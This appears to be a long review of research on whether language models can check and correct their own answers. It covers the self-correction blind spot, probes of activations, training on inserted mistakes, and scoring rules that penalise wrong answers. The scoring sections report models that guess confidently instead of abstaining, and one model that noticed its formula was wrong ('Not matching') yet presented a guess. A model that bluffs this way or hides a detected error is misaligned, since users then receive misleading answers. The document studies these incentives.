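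Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking answers by models in the same family, such as two sizes of Llama 3, and most from checking answers by models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own answers, and they accepted more of the wrong answers that they or other models in their family produced.

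After reasoning training, Qwen3 solved far more problems, but it also accepted more of its own mistakes and gained less from checking its own answers. It became much more useful for checking answers from other model families.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to similarity. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Similarity may not be the whole explanation, since the unrelated models that a strong model checks are on average weaker than it is, and Zhou and colleagues found that weak models' mistakes are easier to catch.

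Lu and colleagues also considered the explanation suggested earlier for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, that reasoning models already check their answers while solving a problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek-R1 family's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Another check of the same kind will probably miss the errors that the earlier checks missed.

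The study did not ask for backward checks in particular, so it does not settle whether they would help a model that checks itself.

### When checking is easier than solving

Filling in a hard Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. 3SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem described earlier, can also take a long search to solve but is quick to check. In Lu and colleagues' study, gains were larger on these two tasks and the two mathematics tests than on the tests of knowledge.

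The gains were smaller for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Freivalds' algorithm can check a product faster than the usual method can compute it, although Lu and colleagues write that no such shortcut exists. To test whether C is the product of A and B, the algorithm picks a random column of numbers *r* and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. For grids with *n* rows and columns, this takes about 3*n*² multiplications, whereas computing the product the usual way takes *n*³. Repeating the test a few times will almost certainly expose a wrong product. A quick check may therefore exist without helping a model that fails to generate it.

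Factual recall has no such shortcut. If a chatbot answers that George W. Bush was US president in 2006, it can check this only by recalling when Bush was in office, which is the same knowledge it needed to answer. If it has the dates wrong, the check will probably confirm the mistake.

An answer can also satisfy the question's conditions and still be wrong. In a Sudoku or a 3SAT problem, any solution that obeys the rules is acceptable. But if a question asks for the smallest whole number above 1 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 and by 3, 13 passes both division tests, yet the right answer is 7. To reject 13, the checker has to look for smaller numbers that also pass, which is much of the work of solving the problem. Questions that ask for every solution, or for the number of solutions, are hard to check for the same reason.

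*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines backward checks with forward ones. The backward check tests the answer against the question's conditions. The forward check goes through the solution's main claims in order, testing whether each follows from what came before, and also tests whether the solution covers every part of the question. If a check fails and the model revises its answer, the new answer has to pass both checks. The model can use software for algebra and arithmetic, so this is not intrinsic self-correction. The table shows the percentage of right answers on 170 competition problems.

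| Model | First answer | Backward check only | Forward check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning off | 22.9 | 29.4 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning on | 50.6 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off | 44.1 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 88.8 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 88.8 |
| Average of all seven settings | 45.6 | 54.4 | 61.4 | 65.7 |

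The forward check's lead in the averages comes mostly from GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off. Going through a solution claim by claim probably let that model do the reasoning it had skipped the first time. Without that row, the backward check averages 58.6% and the forward check 59.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning on, the strongest setting, showed no net change. Across all seven settings, the combined system corrected 40% of the wrong answers and made 4% of the right ones wrong.

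Backward checking is even harder to use on proofs. The question already states the conclusion, so a faulty proof ends in the same line as a sound one, and they differ only in their steps. *AgentV-RL* (2026), which trains models to act as verifiers, describes a backward procedure that might suit proofs better. The verifier starts from a solution's conclusion and works back to check whether the question and established facts justify it. But this still means checking the steps, in reverse order, with no number to compare at the end.

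Advice can at least conflict with the facts in the question. For example, a backward check would catch a holiday plan that costs more than the user's budget. But many bad plans also fit the budget, so *f* is high and passing the check is only weak evidence that a plan is good.

### Whether models check backwards unprompted

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, counted several habits in models' reasoning, including verification and backtracking (abandoning a failed approach). They used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Verification in this game mostly means comparing a result with the target, which is a simple form of backward verification.

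The researchers trained two small models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers and a small bonus for the correct format. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen verified and backtracked much more than Llama from the start, and its score rose as it did both more often. Later in training, it stopped commenting on its results and tried one combination after another until it reached the target. Counts of explicit checks can therefore miss some checking.

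The researchers tested whether the habits caused the improvement by fine-tuning Llama on 1,000 examples of Countdown reasoning that showed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked equally well, whereas filler text of the same length did not help. When the examples showed all the habits together, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened backward chaining.

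Gandhi and colleagues also found few instances of these habits in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text. When they trained Llama further on documents that contained the habits, rewritten as questions with reasoning and answers, it again caught up with Qwen. Training on similar text without the habits helped little. So the increase in checking that DeepSeek saw under outcome rewards may depend on a model already checking occasionally. The evidence comes from one game and mainly two small models, and the game makes checking unusually easy because the question includes the target.

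Reasoning models clearly check their work a great deal, but the published counts don't separate backward verification from other kinds of checking. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in which models comment on their own reasoning while solving mathematics problems. In Qwen3-8B, between 40% and 58% of these steps were rechecks of an earlier result, and most only confirmed it. A recheck could be a repeated calculation or a test against the question's conditions. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) and *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) also use one label for putting an answer back into the problem, double-checking a sum and trying another method.

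## Why models leave standing mistakes they can recognise

A model may leave a mistake in its answer because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Training data could explain the second case. Text from the internet rarely shows a mistake followed immediately by its correction, as Ye, Xu and colleagues point out in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). A model trained to continue such text would rarely write "Wait" after a wrong number, even if it could do the sum correctly.

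### The same mistake in two places

Tsui designed Self-Correction Bench to tell these two cases apart. Each item pairs a question with a wrong answer or solution. In one version, the mistake is in the user's message, and the model replies to it. In the other, the same words begin the model's own reply, as if the model had written them, and it continues from there. One item asks for 1 + 1 and gives the answer 3. The model objected and gave 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but when the 3 was in its own reply, it stopped there without correcting it.

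The self-correction blind spot compares the two versions:

Blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | error in own reply) / P(right final answer | same error in user's message).

On one set of word problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in its own reply. The model's blind spot, meaning the proportional drop in accuracy between the two cases, is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 97%.

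Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode switched off. The three test sets were 286 trivial questions like the sum above, 1,313 GSM8K problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 had inserted into the solution, and 448 harder mathematics problems with a solution containing a real mistake by a language model. The average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers. Its middle rows give the results when Tsui added a single word after the error in the model's own reply.

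| Where the error was | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Own reply, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| Own reply, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Own reply, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

Individual models differ widely from these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B corrected only 0.4%. Two commercial models that allowed this kind of test also had blind spots, of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The effect also appears outside mathematics. On the puzzles about swapped objects that Tyen and colleagues had used, Qwen3-14B answered correctly 99.6% of the time when the faulty reasoning came from the user, but only 9.6% when it was in its own reply.

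The position of the error in the conversation could explain these results, even if models do not judge their own work more leniently. When a user's message contains a wrong answer, the model has a whole new reply in which to correct it. But a reply that already states an answer looks finished, so the most probable next token may be the one that ends it. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

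Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. Qwen3-32B provides similar evidence, because the same network can run with reasoning on or off. Averaged over the three sets, it corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning still off but "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on. Reasoning models generally had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they did slightly better when the error was in their own reply.

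However, "Wait" hints that something is wrong, and every item in this benchmark contains an error. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often the word would lead a model to abandon a right answer, the problem that made the prompted reviews in Huang and colleagues' study fail.

### Recovery without a hint

Some models recover from inserted errors without any such hint. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model altered a number, an operation or a phrase in them, and the first model continued from the altered version. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two large models without reasoning training, solved 43.1% and 41.8% of the GSM8K problems after the alteration, compared with about 95% without it. They also solved slightly more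 than half of a set of competition problems after the alteration. On the altered GSM8K solutions, three smaller models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, solved only 9% to 12% of the problems, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.3%.

In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the alteration changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 used the wrong figure, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and recalculated. This kind of error is fairly easy to find because it contradicts a number in the question. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations may have made recovery artificially easy. A model that takes 20% of the wrong price for the jacket has copied every number correctly, so checking its numbers against the question would not reveal the error.

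Another reasoning model in the study, QwQ 32B Preview, solved 66.4% of the altered GSM8K problems when it had written the opening itself, but only 24.0% when a different model had. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ began its usual self-questioning only if the opening was in a familiar style. So even after reasoning training, a model may correct itself only in some kinds of text.

### What the training examples contain

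Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data. Words that signal a change of mind are nearly absent from ordinary datasets but common in two collections written by reasoning models. In the ordinary datasets, even an example at the 99th percentile had only two such words, while in the larger reasoning collection, an example at the first percentile had 14. Part of this difference comes from length, because Tsui counted these words per example and reasoning models write much longer examples. But a model can hardly learn to correct itself from an ordinary dataset in which most examples contain no correction at all.

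To test whether the data causes the blind spot, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included errors and corrections. The training used LoRA, a method that needs little compute because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original network unchanged. The average blind spot across the three sets of items fell by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematics problems even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so it had probably learned a general habit rather than more mathematics.

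The percentage makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was, because the blind spot also shrinks when the model gets worse at correcting errors in the user's message. On the GSM8K items, its success rate on those errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, while its success rate on errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

Models seem to learn some ability to correct errors from next-word prediction, even before fine-tuning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested 40 snapshots of OLMo 2 models taken during this first stage of training. The researchers gave each snapshot a chain of thought with a planted error, followed by "Wait,". On a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, snapshots with more training recovered more often and increasingly did so by pointing out the error. They also recovered more often with training when the researchers left out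 "Wait,", though less often than with it. The researchers were surprised that ordinary web text had taught the models this much, but trillions of tokens can contain many corrections even if they are rare.

The study also suggests how "Wait" works. Its effect on accuracy closely matched the formula

accuracy with "Wait" = *e* × *M* + (1 − *e*) × *N*.

Here *e* is the share of cases in which the model points out a mistake, *M* is its accuracy when the added words are "Wait, I made a mistake", and *N* is its accuracy with no added words and no comment on the error. So "Wait" helps by making the model more likely to say that there is a mistake. After saying so, the model performs about as well as if someone had told it. Because the planted chains were all wrong, this study doesn't show how often "Wait" would produce a false alarm either.

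### Signals inside the network

A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the differences. This average is a direction in activation space that reflects whether text comes from the model or the user. Tsui then subtracted it from the activations while the model processed an error in its own reply, which made them more like the activations for a user's error.

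Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the direction that represents whose turn it is raised accuracy on the GSM8K items from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random direction of the same size raised it to 2.8% at most. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 60.8%. A direction computed from the GSM8K items also worked on the harder mathematics problems. The network's representation of whose turn it is therefore affects whether it corrects an error, but it cannot be the only cause, because accuracy stayed well below the level for errors in the user's message. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so "Wait" must work mostly through a different mechanism.

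Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a different direction linked to backtracking. They compared the original Llama-3.1-8B, trained on next-word prediction, with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts and computed the direction from activations shortly before a change of course. Adding the original model's direction to the fine-tuned model's activations made that model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, but adding it to the original model had no such effect. Apparently the original model already computed something relevant to backtracking, and fine-tuning connected it to behaviour.

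This evidence comes from one pair of models, and the researchers counted words rather than successful corrections. The direction was also present in much of the text where no backtracking followed, so it does not simply signal an error.

If conversational role matters this much, an easy remedy would be to show the model its answer as someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a fresh session review the output, with no record that the model wrote it. The researchers expect this to remove the trigger for the blind spot, but did not measure the blind spot. The remedy would also work only if the model could recognise its real mistakes when someone else presented them, which Tsui's data give reason to doubt.

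### Mistakes that models make themselves

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns errors that someone else put into the text. Tsui also took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models in a user's message. The models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the mistakes, depending on the model and the source of the mistakes.

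Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer on 89.5% of GSM8K items when an error was planted in the user's message, but caught only 6.4% of its own mathematical mistakes. Many of those mistakes were on olympiad-level problems, which are much harder than GSM8K. Difficulty explains only part of the gap, because the model still caught only 12.5% of its mistakes when the two hardest sources were excluded.

Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the mistakes that a model has the knowledge to catch. Some of the successes could be lucky second attempts, since the experiment did not compare them with fresh attempts at the problem. The failures are ambiguous too, because although lack of knowledge probably explains many of them, a model may miss a mistake it could correct even when the mistake is in a user's message. The 64.5% blind spot applies to deliberately inserted errors, usually in problems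 that the model could solve, so it does not mean that models could correct 64.5% of their everyday mistakes if prompted.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* shows the same contrast. On GSM8K, the amount of training correlated with the rate of recovery at 0.84 for planted errors but 0.26 for the models' own. With more training, the models more often stated that their own answer was wrong, but they seldom found the right one. The test of the models' own errors used only questions that every snapshot of a given size had got wrong, so it was bound to be hard.

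*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* hypothesises that stronger models make "deeper" errors. A weak model may get a sum wrong that it would get right on a second try, while a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to come from misunderstanding the problem. In that study, two weaker models corrected their mistakes at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one.

A wrong answer may also shape the reasoning meant to test it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters favoured each option of a multiple-choice question before any reasoning. They looked most closely at Mistral-7B on questions about everyday knowledge. When the model strongly favoured one option at the start, its chain of thought was shorter, gave fewer reasons against the other options, and more often ended in the same answer.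 When it was confident in a wrong answer, its final answer was mostly still wrong. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that a model rechecking its work often draws on whatever produced the mistake.

### What a model's internal states reveal about its mistakes

To study real mistakes under controlled conditions, Ye and colleagues trained language models from scratch on computer-generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each room of a school. The arithmetic was simple enough that mistakes came almost entirely from faulty logic. Each sentence of a solution names one quantity and then computes it. The most common mistake was to name a quantity before computing the numbers it depends on.

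The researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations. Immediately after a model named a quantity, the probe predicted whether that quantity was ready to be computed. It was right 99% of the time across all quantities. When a model had just made its first mistake, the probe identified the quantity as not ready in about 60% of cases. The models had seen only correct solutions in training, so nobody had taught them to notice mistakes.

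A model may name a quantity that its own activations show is not ready. According to Ye and colleagues, this happens because the network has to consider many candidates at once before writing the name. It focuses on the chosen one only afterwards, so the problem becomes apparent when the name is already part of the text.

In the other 40% of cases, the probe found no sign of the mistake in the activations. An earlier paper in the same series, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2024), concluded that many mistakes come from errors in the network's internal computation rather than the randomness of sampling. A probe could detect some of these mistakes before the model had written the first step of its solution.

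Ye and colleagues then used the probe to trigger corrections. Whenever it flagged a mistake, the software deleted the last sentence and had the model write another, up to ten times per solution. On the hardest problems in one test, which needed more steps than any in training, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector would have helped much more. The 99% figure covers all quantities, but the probe missed about two in five of the actual mistakes. Even when the probe caught one, the model chose its new sentence from much the same probabilities as before, so it could find a better step only by chance.

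### Pretraining on mistakes and their corrections

Ye and colleagues next put mistakes into the training text. At random points in a solution, they inserted a quantity that was not ready to be computed, then a marker that meant "go back", then the correct step. Models trained on this text from the start solved 95% of the same hard problems, compared with 78% for models trained on the same amount of error-free text. Models did best when the chance of an inserted mistake at each step was one half, the highest rate tested.

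Training on text full of mistakes can teach a model what to do after one without teaching it to make many. At any given point, a particular wrong quantity is still less likely than a right one, so a model that picks probable tokens mostly writes correct steps. When the chance of a mistake in the training text was 20%, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

Training on fake mistakes also worked. Ye and colleagues took correct solutions and inserted the name of a quantity from a later sentence as a mistake, without checking whether that quantity could already be calculated. Models trained on this text reached 91% accuracy. Developers could produce such text automatically from any collection of step-by-step solutions.

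Fine-tuning worked much less well. The researchers took a model that had seen only error-free text and trained it with LoRA on solutions in which the chance of a mistake was 20%. Its accuracy on the hard problems had been 78%. After fine-tuning it was between 63% and 79%, depending on the settings, while a model trained on such solutions from the start reached 92%. Retraining all of the network's weights did work, reaching 88%, but it took as much text as the original training. The probe had needed only a tiny change to the network. The ability to detect mistakes was therefore easy to add, but correcting them required the network to compute something different from before.

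This appears to contradict Tsui, who greatly reduced Llama's blind spot with LoRA and only 5,306 examples. The results probably differ because Llama had already seen some corrections in trillions of tokens of web text, whereas Ye and colleagues' models had seen none. A little fine-tuning may be enough to bring out an ability the model learned in pretraining, but not to create that ability.

### Why inserted mistakes can fail to teach correction

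Training on inserted mistakes can also fail almost completely. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the training solutions and followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training did not score the wrong steps, so the models learned to respond to mistakes without learning to make them.

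Compared with fine-tuning on correct solutions alone, this improved multiplication scores by less than 5 points. Sudoku scores improved by roughly 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

The models had learned to recognise inserted mistakes very well, but not natural ones, which are mistakes the same model made after fine-tuning only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the inserted mistakes and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the inserted mistakes and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the natural mistakes on multiplication but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct a mistake, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

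When the researchers drew 10,000 artificial mistakes for each natural multiplication error, more than 95% of the natural errors appeared among them exactly, so the kind of mistake probably doesn't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context does. An inserted mistake falls at a random point, where the model would usually have written the right step, so it stands out. A natural mistake is the step to which the model gave the highest probability. If the model computes that step again in the same way, it will probably get the same result and miss the mistake.

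This helps reconcile the experiments. Tsui tested the fine-tuned Llama on planted errors, and Wu and colleagues' models also did well on that kind of test. Neither these results nor Silver and colleagues' recoveries show that a model has learned to correct its own mistakes.

Ye and colleagues' success is harder to explain away, because they measured accuracy on solutions that the models wrote themselves. Their models saw corrections throughout training, not just in a final stage. The mistakes also suited the method, since a quantity named too early is easier to recognise once the model has written its name, and the model can then pick another, whereas writing down a wrong sum doesn't make the error easier to recognise. Ease of recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because illegal Sudoku moves are also easy to recognise, and Wu and colleagues' models still missed most of their own.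 The amount of training may matter as much as the kind of mistake.

Training on real corrections does not always solve the problem either. *First Try Matters* (2025) varied the share of fine-tuning examples in which a reasoning model had replaced a wrong answer with a right one, but the fine-tuned models became no better at correcting their own wrong answers. The developers of SCoRe, a method for teaching correction by reinforcement learning, likewise found that fine-tuning on examples of corrections was not enough.

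In reinforcement learning, a model trains on the mistakes it currently makes, in the places where it makes them. As the model improves, its mistakes change, and so does the training. Wu and colleagues think this is why reinforcement learning has produced self-correction and imitating examples with inserted mistakes has not, although they did not run a reinforcement-learning experiment themselves.

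## What training scores pay for: answers, guesses and checks

Chatbots may rarely correct themselves because their training data lacks examples of it, or because training doesn't reward checking. The argument for the second explanation has four steps, and there is an objection to each.

1. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In practice, though, it can fail to find the behaviour that scores best.
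2. None of the usual scores rewards a check in itself. But a score for right answers does reward a check that turns a wrong answer into a right one.
3. The usual scores rank "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. This holds for most tests with an answer key, but a human rater may well prefer an honest admission to an obvious falsehood.
4. A model therefore learns to guess when it is unsure, instead of looking for its mistakes. But reasoning models check their work often, and developers trained them with just such scores.

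### What each stage rewards

Next-word prediction rewards a check only where the document contains one, and it rewards predicting an author's mistake as much as predicting the correction.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this stage would produce confident falsehoods, called hallucinations, even if every training document were true. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

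Their proof compares writing with judging. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements from the documents and random false ones, then uses the model to sort them. A statement counts as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ.

Here V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model might write. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of statements above the cut-off in the model's output and their share in the documents. Next-word training tends to keep δ small.

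For a birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so V/E is small too. If the documents never mention a person's birthday, the model will judge possible dates badly, so it must also write many wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the documents appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after this stage.

Checking can't supply a missing fact. The jacket problem is different because percentages follow a rule a model can learn. Kalai and colleagues give letter counting as an example of a mistake that doesn't come from a missing fact. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and correctly counted one.

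The proof covers models that have only been trained to predict the next word. Later training could teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer, but whether it does depends on the training scores.

Preference scores reward whatever raters like. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research in which raters often preferred confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and argues that reward models learn this bias. If so, an answer that ends its self-check by expressing doubt would score lower. But Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, so these scores don't always favour bluffing.

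With outcome rewards, a check counts only through its effect on the final answer.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

Abstaining and answering wrongly both score 0, so any answer that might be right is worth giving. A model that guesses right one time in ten earns 100 points on 1,000 questions, and also gives 900 wrong answers.

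Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. o4-mini was the better model by accuracy, but if each correct answer had earned a point and each wrong answer had lost one, GPT-5-mini would have scored −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

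The same arithmetic determines what a check is worth. If a model gives 1,000 answers and 700 are right, the more reliable check from the earlier example, which passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, flags 240 wrong answers and 35 right ones. If the model can't improve on the flagged answers, replacing them with "I don't know" removes 240 errors but loses 35 points, so the model scores best by giving them anyway.

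So finding an error adds nothing to the score unless the model can fix it. If a second attempt fixed half of the 240 wrong answers and spoiled all 35 right ones, the score would rise by 85 points. Such net gains explain how outcome rewards can strengthen checking in mathematics, where a second attempt often succeeds.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that detected an error but failed to repair it. The model, trained with ordinary outcome rewards, was looking for the smallest possible number of roots of a function. Its formula gave 2, but its own example had 5. It wrote "Not matching" and then guessed, and the user would have seen only the guess.

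Kalai and colleagues found the same kind of scoring in ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine of them give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies out of ten. The marking instructions seem to give 3 or 4 to an unhelpful "I don't know" and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

The claim that benchmarks affect training is an inference. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models, but they didn't measure how much this affects the models. The case against outcome rewards is more direct, because these rewards apply right-or-wrong scoring in training itself.

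### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target *t*. The instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is now

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

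This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering beats abstaining only above the stated confidence.

With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version gives it as 2, an error that the *Nature* version corrects.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 75% the expected score is exactly 0, and at 70% it is −0.2. With *t* at 0, there is no penalty and the model should always guess.

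Exams have long penalized wrong answers, and earlier research on hallucination has used such penalties too. The proposal also states the penalty in the question, which is less common. Without a stated penalty, a model has no indication of whether a user wants a best guess or only a safe answer, and no single rate of abstaining suits both.

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the value of a simple check. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The table shows the average score per question when the instructions didn't mention the scoring.

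| Model | No penalty, no check | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1, no check | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The same check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. But it raised every model's score when the scoring deducted a point for each error.

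When the question stated the scoring, the models mostly abstained more as the target rose, even without special training. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also state how confident it is, which leaves the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

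R = c − (*q* − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer stated with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one stated with full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

To see why honesty is optimal, suppose the answer has probability *p* of being right. The expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

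Subtracting this from *p*, the expected value of c, gives an expected reward of

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.20. The average reward for stating the true chance is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right.

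Statisticians call a score with this honesty property a proper scoring rule, but not every such rule works here. A logarithmic rule also makes honesty optimal, but an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0, so the model would gain by answering wrongly on purpose. The squared error avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1 point.

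Damani and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B, a model trained only to predict the next word, and trained it further on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that some questions were much harder to answer than others. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence level.

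They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Outcome reward minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

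The new reward made the model's confidence far more accurate, with almost no loss of right answers. On unfamiliar tests, ordinary outcome rewards made calibration worse than before training. The new reward cut calibration error to 0.21, roughly half its level before training, but that is still large. In a separate run on mathematics, calibration error was 0.10 with the new reward and 0.26 with ordinary outcome rewards, and accuracy was nearly the same.

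This reward can be derived from confidence targets. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) count a model's answer if its stated confidence reaches a target *t*, and treat it as an abstention otherwise. They rescale the scores for each target so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. Averaging over all targets from 0 to 1 gives exactly Damani and colleagues' formula. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves more generally that weighting the targets unequally produces a family of rewards that a model cannot raise by misstating its confidence.

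### What a check is worth under each rule

The table compares the scoring rules on the same 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. It gives the highest expected score for a model that can give an answer, withhold it or change its stated confidence, but cannot correct it. The reliable check and the weak check both pass 95% of right answers, but the reliable one passes 20% of wrong answers and the weak one passes 90%.

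| Scoring rule | No check | Reliable check | Weak check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | 400 | 605 | 400 |
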